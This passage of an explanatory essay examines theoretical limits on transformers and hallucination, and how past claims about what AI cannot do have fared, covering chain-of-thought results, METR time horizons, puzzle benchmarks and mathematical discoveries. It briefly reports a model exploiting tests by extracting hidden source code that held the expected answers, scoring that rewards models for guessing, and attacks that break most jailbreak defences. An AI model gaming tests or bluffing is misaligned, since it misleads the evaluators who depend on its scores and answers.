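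Merrill and Sabharwal also speculate that any network as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. If they are right, these limits come from the same parallelism that makes it practical to train such large models.

### Writing out the steps

The depth theorem assumes that a model answers at once. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their setup does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output. Most current models do this through a chain of thought. With the cups, the model can write down the new order after every swap, so each pass through the network only has to apply one swap to the last order written.

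*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much intermediate steps add. For an input of n tokens, they help little, if at all, when their number grows like log n. If the number grows in proportion to n, a transformer can follow any finite-state machine, which is a process that is always in one of a fixed number of states. The cups are an example with 120 states, one for each order. With about n² steps, a transformer can find out whether a route connects two places in a network of one-way streets. If the number of steps can grow like any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

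The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer can't erase anything it has written, so it keeps a log of every action. It determines what is in a square of the tape by using attention to find the latest log entry about that square.

Experiments with small networks agree with the theory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes tests on four arithmetic problems, three of them serial, including a general version of the cup puzzle. It reports that transformers could express the right function for the serial problems only with a chain of thought.

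Writing out intermediate steps is slow, because every token in the chain takes another full pass through the network. In the earlier example of a model read from memory, each token took a fifth of a second. At that speed, an immediate answer about a thousand swaps would take a fifth of a second, while writing one token per swap would take more than three minutes. For the street problem, a map described in 10,000 tokens could need around 100 million steps, which would take 230 days. Merrill and Sabharwal write that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is "likely intractable in practice".

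No cleverer design of the chain can make this cost disappear for every problem. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that slightly more steps always let transformers solve strictly more problems. If CoT(r(n)) is the class of yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve in about r(n) steps, where r(n) is at least n, then

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

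for every ε above zero. For example, there is a problem that they can solve in about n^1.01 steps but not in any fixed multiple of n.

Le and colleagues first prove a much coarser result, that t⁹ steps are more powerful than t steps. They do this by translating transformers into ordinary programs and back, which lets them use a classic theorem about computing time. They then prove the finer result by adding blanks to the end of the input, which makes it longer and so increases the number of steps allowed. If n and n^1.01 steps were equally powerful, this padding would show that n^1.01 and n^1.02 were too, then n^1.02 and n^1.03, and so on up to n⁹. Then n⁹ steps would be no more powerful than n steps, which contradicts the coarse result. Unlike most of the depth results, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

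A transformer with a long enough chain of thought is therefore a general-purpose computer, with the same limits as any other. It can't solve the halting problem, and it gets no shortcut to NP-hard problems. Merrill and Sabharwal show that suitable numerical settings for the network exist, but not that training on examples can find them. Their construction also uses an idealised form of attention. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues shows that transformers with ordinary attention can imitate any Turing machine, provided the chain can be as long as necessary. But real models can hold only a limited amount of text.

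### A wrong answer for every model

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In January 2024, Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli published a proof titled *Hallucination is Inevitable*. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) restates the argument, a diagonal proof like Turing's that starts by listing the models and the questions and recording what each model answers.

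| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **no** |
| "True" answer | no | yes | yes |

The last row reverses the answers in bold. Model A is then wrong about question 1, model B about question 2 and model C about question 3. The same procedure works for an endless list of models, as long as a program can generate the list and run every model in it. The list can include every stage of every model's training, so more data or a better architecture won't prevent these errors.

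The true answers in this proof, however, are chosen to contradict the models. The theorem shows that for any list of models, there is an imaginable set of truths about which every model on the list gets at least one answer wrong. It doesn't show that they fail on the truths of our world, such as those about chemistry or French history. The proof constructs the last row by a procedure that a program can carry out, so in each of these imagined worlds some program answers every question correctly, though that program isn't on the list.

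Mohsin and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that models without hallucinations are "mathematically impossible". They also say that each model must err on infinitely many questions. Their printed proof of that doesn't work, because it picks the model to contradict on question k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof contradicts each model only once. Going through the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on would fix this, because that order returns to every model infinitely many times. But Mohsin and colleagues are wrong to infer that hallucination is pervasive, since infinitely many errors can still be rare. There are infinitely many powers of ten, for example, but only ten among the first billion whole numbers.

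Their argument from the halting problem is stronger, because the correct answers are fixed in advance. Any model that answers "stops" or "runs forever" for every program must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, somebody could add a list of corrections and have the perfect checker that Turing proved impossible. This is a real logical limit, but it applies only to a model that always gives one of the two answers. Termination provers avoid it by sometimes returning "unknown".

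A language model can do the same. If "I don't know" doesn't count as a false answer, a model that gives only that reply never hallucinates. The theorems rule out complete and correct answers to everything, but this model, though useless, falls short of that without saying anything false.

In a different reply from 2025, Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues accept the diagonal result but prove that hallucinations can be made statistically negligible if the training data are good and plentiful enough. To see how both can be true, suppose that people's questions follow a fixed pattern in which very long ones are very rare. Then questions above a certain length make up less than a millionth of all those asked. Only finitely many questions are that length or shorter, so a program could contain the right answer to each of them. It would be wrong less than once in a million questions, even if it were wrong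 about every longer one.

This reply shows only what is possible with enough data, and the amount needed could be very large. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of a hundred words. Nobody could collect the answers one by one, so a practical model has to find patterns that cover many questions at once, and some facts don't follow any such pattern.

### Birthdays and other facts without a pattern

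In 2024 the computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a lower limit on how often certain language models hallucinate. Their proof uses facts like a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from the person's name. The limit applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things happen. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. Training a model to predict the next word pushes it towards calibration.

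Suppose a training collection contains a million statements, each giving one person's birthday, and 200,000 of them are about people who appear only once. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that its subject appears nowhere else in the collection. So a new statement from the same source would have about a 20% chance of being about someone who isn't in the collection. This method of estimating how much a sample is missing goes back to Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good.

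A calibrated model imitates its source, so about 20% of its statements will also be about people outside the collection. It has never met their birthdays and gets about one in 365 of them right by luck. The model will therefore make false statements about 20% of the time, even if the training data contain no errors. In Kalai and Vempala's bound,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections.

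If the model's probabilities are off by 5 percentage points, the minimum error rate falls from 20% to about 15%. A model that only repeats statements from its training data would make no errors, but it would be badly miscalibrated because it would assign zero probability to the 20% of statements that are about new people.

The bound doesn't cover facts that follow a rule, such as sums. It also doesn't explain errors about facts that usually appear many times in the training data, such as Kalai and Vempala's example of the titles of books and articles. Those errors must have other causes, which better training might remove.

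For birthdays, the barrier is an information limit, because the data don't contain the answer. Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a model of finite size can't memorise an unlimited number of unrelated facts. That is true, but it matters little for birthdays. Each takes about 8.5 bits, so those of eight billion people would need about 8.5 gigabytes. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each takes up more than 200 times as much space. It has room for the dates, but most of them weren't in its training data. If someone gives it access to a register of births, it can look them up.

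### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published in September 2025 by Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues at OpenAI, examines why models make up a person's birthday instead of saying that the information is missing. The paper first extends the earlier result by linking the production of answers to an easier task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. A model that produced only valid statements could also be used to recognise them, by checking whether it gives a statement a high enough probability. So a model that often makes mistakes in recognition will also produce false statements, at a rate roughly at least twice its rate of recognition mistakes.

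This applies to the first stage of training. Companies then train models further, partly to reduce such errors, but the errors persist. Kalai and colleagues blame the way people test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Mohsin and colleagues make the same complaint about several widely used tests. Developers who choose models by their scores will therefore end up with models that guess.

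OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model scores two points higher under the usual scoring. If each wrong answer lost a point, it would score −51 and the newer one −4. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state such a penalty openly. If the instructions are to answer only when more than 75% confident, a wrong answer should lose three points. At exactly 75% confidence, the expected gain from answering is then 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, so a less confident model scores better on average by abstaining.

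They say outright that hallucinations are not inevitable. Their example is a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would be a poor chatbot. The newer model's results also show the drawback of caution, since it left more than half of the questions unanswered, and it still got about a quarter of all the questions wrong. Abstaining at the right moments requires a reliable estimate of one's own chance of being right. Current models have only a rough estimate, but none of these theorems rules out improving it.

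### An auction inside the model

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), by Karpowicz of Samsung's AI centre in Warsaw, offers a different kind of proof. It treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each holding some knowledge and competing to influence the answer. The substantially revised 2026 version attaches conditions to the result that the title doesn't suggest.

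He wants the auction to have four properties. Each part should do best by reporting its knowledge honestly. The credits and charges for the parts' contributions should add up to zero, which he interprets as not creating confidence out of nothing. Every part with relevant knowledge should gain from participating, and the final answer should be the best that the available knowledge allows. His main theorem is that no auction can have all four properties if the parts "contest" some relevant fact, meaning that they all hold it and claim it.

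The proof uses a result from economics. An auction that gets both honest reports and the best outcome must credit each part for what its report adds. It can recover the credit only through charges that don't depend on the part's own report, because otherwise the part could gain by lying. Suppose there are two parts, and the total credit equals the number of different facts they reveal.

1. If both keep quiet, the credit is 0, so the charges must add up to 0.
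2. If only one of them reveals a fact, the credit is 1, so the charges must rise by 1. The increase has to fall on the other part.
3. If both reveal a fact, both increases apply and the charges add up to 2.
4. If the facts are different, the credit is also 2 and the account balances. If they are the same fact, the credit is only 1 and it doesn't.

The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion is easy to avoid. Karpowicz shows that the account can balance if one part stays out of the auction, or if a single answer can express the whole relevant truth. With three parts, all three must share the same fact, and it isn't enough for each pair to share one. Economists also know schemes that balance exactly if honesty only has to be the best strategy on average. Karpowicz adds that his proof never uses the requirement that every part should gain, and he leaves experimental tests to future work. Applying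 the proof to a real transformer assumes that its parts behave like these bidders.

The step from an unbalanced account to a false answer has a bigger problem. Karpowicz's second theorem is about averaging forecasts. Each forecast's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose one part gave the outcome a probability of 90% and another gave it 10%. Their penalties are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20, while the averaged forecast of 50% has a penalty of only 0.69. Karpowicz calls the gap of 0.51 a sign of excess confidence, but the averaged forecast is less certain than either of the original two.

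In Karpowicz's third theorem, which concerns transformers directly, there is always a gap, but its size depends on how the analyst divides the network into parts. The output is the same however the network is divided. Karpowicz accepts this and says the gap is a diagnostic of the accounting and doesn't show whether an answer is unsupported. He also writes that the theorem doesn't prove that any output must be false.

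In the discussion, he compares his results with Gödel's incompleteness theorems but warns that the comparison is only a historical analogy. His theorems don't follow from Gödel's and don't have the same scope. The warning is needed because Mohsin and colleagues cite him to support the claim that no listed family of models can answer all computable questions, although his theorems are about how a model combines what its parts already hold.

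Karpowicz doesn't think that looking things up removes the conflict, since the model still has to combine the documents it finds. But outside evidence does make it possible to check whether the evidence supports the answer. This check is useful, though it can reject true answers and accept false ones. If a model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital when its documents cover only the country's population and largest cities, the check would reject the answer. If a document wrongly states that water boils at 100 °C at any altitude, the check would accept that figure for the top of Everest, where water boils at about 70 °C.

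### The theorems and their ways round

| Theorem | Main assumptions | What it excludes | Known way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison-sorting bound | The program learns about items only by comparing pairs | Sorting n items with fewer than about n log₂ n comparisons | Read the digits, as radix sort does |
| Depth result (Merrill and Sabharwal) | Fixed number of layers, limited precision, immediate answer; for most tasks, also an unproved conjecture | Exact answers to serial tasks of unlimited length | Chain of thought, at the cost of many more passes |
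| Step hierarchy (Le and colleagues) | The number of steps stays within a set budget for each input length | Solving with that budget everything that a slightly larger one allows | Pay for more steps |
| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues) | A program can list the models; the proof picks the truths to contradict them | A listed model that is right whatever the truth may be | Abstain, use a program outside the list, or make errors rare |
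| Halting version (Mohsin and colleagues) | The model must answer "stops" or "runs forever" every time | Being right about all but finitely many programs | Answer "unknown" in hard cases |
| Bound for calibrated models (Kalai and Vempala) | Facts without a pattern; probabilities that match the source | A false-statement rate well below the share of facts seen once | Abstain, look facts up, or collect more data |
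| Auction theorem (Karpowicz) | The parts act as bidders and all contest the same fact | Honesty, balanced credit, participation and the best answer, all at once | Relax one requirement, or keep the parts from contesting the same fact |

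## How have past claims that AI could not do something turned out?

People have predicted what AI can't do since the field began, sometimes from a theorem but more often from a hunch. Many of these predictions have failed, which encourages those who think that AI lacks only knowledge. But it matters how each one failed. If engineers succeeded by enlarging an existing system, the critic underestimated the method, but if they needed a new method, the critic may have been right about the old one. Some predictions still hold, and people disagree about whether others have failed.

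### Perceptrons, playpens and chess

A perceptron is the simplest kind of neural network. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights can't do certain tasks. The smallest example is "exclusive or", which outputs 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

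1. If both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so t is at least 0.
2. If only one input is 1, the output must be 1, so a and b are each greater than t.
3. If both inputs are 1, the output must be 0, so a + b is at most t.
4. But a and b are each greater than t, so a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t. That contradicts step 3.

A second layer lets a network compute exclusive or, because one unit can detect "at least one" and another can detect "both". But nobody had a good way to train such a network, and Minsky and Papert gave their "intuitive judgment" that extending their analysis to more layers would be "sterile", asking other researchers to confirm or reject this. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error, and used it to train a network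 on exclusive or. The new training method showed that Minsky and Papert's judgment about more layers was wrong, although their theorem about single-layer networks is still true.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who finds his toy box. A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen here, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel reasoned that a machine would need an encyclopedia's worth of such knowledge, and he called the idea of supplying it "utterly chimerical". Language models now handle the sentence easily. They learned what they needed from text, without anyone typing in the sizes of boxes and pens.

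The wider claim, that AI could not produce "high quality" translation, is harder to settle. In 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system translated Chinese news as well as people did. Samuel Läubli and colleagues then found that professional translators rated the machine and human versions about equally when they saw single sentences, but preferred the human version when they saw whole documents. Systems have improved a great deal since then, but translators of contracts or poetry can still dispute that the results are high quality.

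Dreyfus was right about the AI he criticised. He attacked the assumption that intelligence consists of applying explicit rules to explicit facts, and he doubted that anyone could write down all the background knowledge people use. From 1984, staff on the Cyc project tried to do this by entering millions of facts and rules by hand, but Cyc never gave computers general common sense. The systems that now recognise faces and hold conversations learned to do so from examples.

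But Dreyfus was wrong that such abilities were beyond digital computers, since neural networks run on them. Both sides misjudged chess. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion until 1997. Dreyfus mocked the weakness of the chess programs of 1965, then lost to one in 1967.

### LeCun's arithmetic

In an interview in January 2022, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because everyone knows it. He thought that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023 chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. Their makers had used the same basic method with more data, larger networks and some further training.

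Carlini made a similar mistake. Around 2021 he was sure that a network trained to predict the next word couldn't stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He now uses such models in his work.

LeCun's other argument is mathematical. Suppose each token a model writes has a probability e of taking the answer off the correct path. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

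If each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a 1,000-token answer is correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 5,000-token answer, it is below 1%. LeCun concluded that long answers were bound to go wrong and that only a major redesign could fix this.

The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate, that errors are independent and that no error is ever repaired, which is the weakest of the three assumptions. If a model checks its work and repairs 99% of its mistakes, the effective error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, and 1,000 steps succeed 99% of the time. Voting can also help. If the model makes three independent attempts at each step and takes the majority answer, the step fails only when at least two attempts are wrong, with probability 3e² − 2e³, or about three in a million. A thousand steps then succeed 99.7% of the time. Checking doesn't help with mistakes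 the model can't recognise, and voting doesn't help if it makes the same mistake on every attempt.

The method's error rate also isn't fixed. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It gives models software tasks that people have also done and estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4, from 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes, according to METR's January revision of its estimates (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

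LeCun's formula can turn these horizons into error rates if a minute of human work counts as one step. GPT-4 would then have failed at about 18% of steps and Opus 4.6 at about 0.1%. With minutes in place of tokens, the worked example above roughly describes Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, which would have a 37% chance of finishing a task of nearly 17 hours. At any given error rate, success does decline with task length as LeCun predicted, but the error rate fell by a factor of almost 200 in three years. Part of that improvement came from training models to reason at length, so size alone does not explain it.

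The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and says she doesn't take the number literally. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite would take a person eight hours or more, and the human times for many long tasks are guesses rather than measurements. Cheating is another problem. In a June summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reports that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to exploit the tests. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

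An outside reanalysis suggests that METR's trend is more reliable than its individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the times humans took on the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%. A systematic error in those times could still make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would bias the trend itself.

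### Benchmarks and real work

AI software that can complete long tasks when a computer can mark the results won't necessarily complete equally long tasks in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026 update) estimates how often its coding agents completed real research tasks inside the company.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
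| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Under LeCun's formula for compounding errors, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, lowering it from 46% to 21%. The agents' success rate fell only to 35%, so length seems to matter less than the formula implies, and the kind of task may matter more. Success rates in OpenAI's breakdown also differed by task, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

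Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the usual charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, whereas an extrapolation of METR's chart implies tasks 33 and 41 times as long. These times aren't directly comparable, because METR's are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that a specialist who knows the work might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would still leave a three- or fourfold gap, though his larger figure for METR is extrapolated from a general index of ability.

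METR has moved towards less tidy tasks, and its November post is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two tests of judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Nobody had claimed to prove that AI could not do either task. A few months of failure are weak evidence of a lasting barrier, but they show that progress on checkable tasks has not yet carried over to these two.

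### The towers that fell over

In June 2025, researchers at Apple seemed to have found a limit on what language models could do. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) gave models four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of N disks needs at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so three disks take seven moves and ten take 1,023. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying people across a river. A simulator checked every move.

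The 2025 paper "The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought, with similar models that lacked this training, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On hard ones, both kinds solved none. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models started to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

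*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared within days. Its human author, Alex Lawsen, thanked the language model Claude Opus for most of the writing. It objects that some answers were too long for the models' output limits, and that some of the river puzzles had no solution. Under the rules, six or more pairs of travellers cannot all cross in a boat that holds three, so models lost marks for failing to solve those puzzles. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one that worked.

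The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, but it doesn't explain the failures on river puzzles with only three pairs, which people can solve in 11 moves. The objection about length is right only for tall towers. If a move takes ten tokens to write, a ten-disk solution takes about 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed, while a thirteen-disk solution would take more than 80,000.

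Part of the collapse may just be the compounding of errors that LeCun described. The ten-disk tower takes at least 1,023 moves, so a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish it in 36% of attempts. At 99%, it would succeed about three times in 100,000, too rarely to show up in an ordinary test. A sudden drop in the score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost an ability.

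In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used language models to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Each call to a model produced only one move, and the system discarded answers that showed signs of confusion and chose each move by a vote among several calls. The researchers supplied the strategy, so this tested whether the models could carry it out, not whether they could discover it. A single model writing the whole answer unaided still has the weakness that *The Illusion of Thinking* found, but this method avoids it with the same kind of model. The two sides now disagree about whether that counts as the model solving the puzzle.

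Planning is a clearer case of a changed method. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University had argued for years that language models can't plan on their own. In one of the group's tests, Blocksworld, a model must give the steps by which a robot arm can rearrange stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third of the small problems. When the group gave the actions in the same problems misleading names, ordinary language models solved fewer than one in twenty, which suggested that they were relying on familiar wording.

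In September 2024 the group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason through a long chain of thought. It solved 97.8% of the small problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of larger problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. A conventional planning program solved all of them, usually in a fraction of a second. A year later, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as a strong conventional planner, though it still did worse when names were disguised. The group was right about the models it had tested, but its conclusion didn't hold for models trained in a new way.

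### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games with no stated rules or goal, so a player has to try things out, guess what counts as winning, and plan. The nonprofit ARC Prize, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026. People with no preparation had solved all 135 games, while the best language model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

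That figure doesn't mean the model solved 0.37% of the games. For each level, the score is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. The human number comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that solved every level but took ten times as many actions would score 1%. One that took 26% more actions than the human would score about 63%.

The results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model retains between moves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI ran the test with two general settings that kept the reasoning and summarised old text when the record grew too long.

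| Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | no figure |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | no figure |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | no figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | no figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, gives those for GPT-6 Astra. The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol may not be comparable, because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims that the score tripled, which would put the starting score near 13%, not 7.8%.

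In the standard column alone, the best score rose from 0.37% to 62.7% in less than six months. The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% in the other column should not be counted as part of that rise, because it came on a single day from a change of harness. Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but not a harness built for the test. His distinction is sensible, because a handmade harness can hide a lack of ability. The Decoder reports that with one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

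It is less clear how general the new skill is. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format was public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, and did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize itself says that a perfect score isn't proof of AGI, because closed games with fixed rules lack the complexity of the real world.

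Carlini offered to write a paper with anyone who could devise tasks that people find trivial and that models would still fail after a year or two. He thought there was a 70% chance that models would succeed at such tasks by then. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark wasn't part of that offer, but it is close to what he had in mind, and models beat it after about half a year.

### Carlini's lines

Carlini also asked sceptics to commit to a specific claim about what language models would never do, and he suggested four. In March 2025, he thought three of these claims were already partly wrong.

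One claim is that the models can't learn from a handful of examples, or learn a new board game from its rules. He cited OpenAI's o3, which had solved puzzles from the first ARC-AGI test with fewer than four examples each, though at great expense. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 weakens this claim further, because its games don't come with rules.

Another claim is that a model can't be better than its training data. Carlini mentions a chess network that was trained only on games between weak players and played better than any of them. This is possible because weak players make different mistakes. In a given position, one may overlook a threat that most of the others see, so the move the network predicts as most likely is often better than a typical player's choice. The prediction works like a majority vote, and it fails where nearly all the players make the same mistake.

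A third line of argument concerns the fixed number of steps in one pass through a network. A chain of thought gets around this limit, but models have also improved without one. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on tasks that it had to answer immediately. It estimates that the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work. The estimate is rough because the model did so well on most tasks. The result doesn't contradict the theorem about depth, but it shows how much a model can do within the limit the theorem sets.

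The claim Carlini took most seriously is that language models can't generate new knowledge. He called this "maybe the last barrier" he could think of, but found it hard to define because most new ideas apply old ones to a different problem.

If the line is defined modestly, a system built around a language model had crossed it before he wrote. In December 2023 Google DeepMind published FunSearch, in which a model proposed millions of short programs, a checker scored them, and the model built on the best ones. One of the programs built a set of 512 points on an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The largest such set mathematicians had found before had 496. Anyone can verify the new set with a computer in moments. A sceptic can fairly object that the result depended as much on the checker as on the model.

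Claims about newer results need separate checks of whether the proof is correct and whether it is new. In October 2025 OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions were correct, but they had already been published. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had found published solutions he didn't know about.

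In January 2026, GPT-5.2 produced an argument for Erdős problem 728, which is about when one product of factorials divides another. Another AI system turned the argument into a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously and that the result didn't seem to be in the literature. He added that people had proved similar results by similar methods.

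Larger claims followed, with less outside confirmation. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s. It concerns networks of points and lines that stay connected when any one line is removed. The conjecture is that every such network has a collection of loops that together use each line exactly twice. OpenAI published the proof, so mathematicians can check it, but the announcement isn't independent confirmation.

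The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argue that the mathematical results from that summer proved less novel than they had seemed once experts looked at them. Their essay, *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, criticizes AI companies' hype and appeared in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*. But a result can use unoriginal methods and still be something nobody knew, as is the case for most mathematics that people publish. So the claim that AI cannot discover anything new is false if taken literally, at least for small results that a computer can verify. Nobody has shown that a model can invent a new branch of mathematics, which may be what many people meant.

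In early December 2026, American security agencies and a group of large technology companies issued statements about recent advances in cryptography and urged a rapid switch to ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Mowshowitz was waiting for the situation to become clearer before covering it fully. The news could change how past claims about AI's limits are judged, but until the details are public, nobody can say how much of the discovery, if any, to credit to AI.

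### What has not been solved

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found they could make a network mistake a picture of a school bus for an ostrich by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have tried to fix this weakness ever since. Nicholas Carlini, who is known largely for breaking their defences, and two colleagues tested nine defences from one leading conference in 2018, and broke six completely and one partly. On a standard test with small colour pictures, the best networks normally get well over 95% right, but only about 74% when an attacker may make tiny changes to the pictures.

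Language models have a similar problem with text written to trick them into breaking their rules. In October 2025, Carlini and colleagues from several AI companies tested 12 recent defences against such attacks and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. No one has proved that a robust network is impossible, and human vision seems to be robust, but more than a decade of effort and a vast increase in scale have not solved the problem.

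Optimists have a poor record too. Carlini quotes Minsky as saying in the 1970s that "in from three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person and be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. The quotation comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which Minsky later said had misquoted him. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals were still short of radiologists ten years later.

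Many researchers also doubt the present approach. In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The 475 respondents were mostly academics who chose to take part, and they answered before most of the results described here. The question was also only about scaling, so someone could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI soon from a new method. The survey is therefore evidence against the claim that today's methods will produce AGI, but it provides very little evidence about whether some program could.

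### Why the failed predictions always seem to lose

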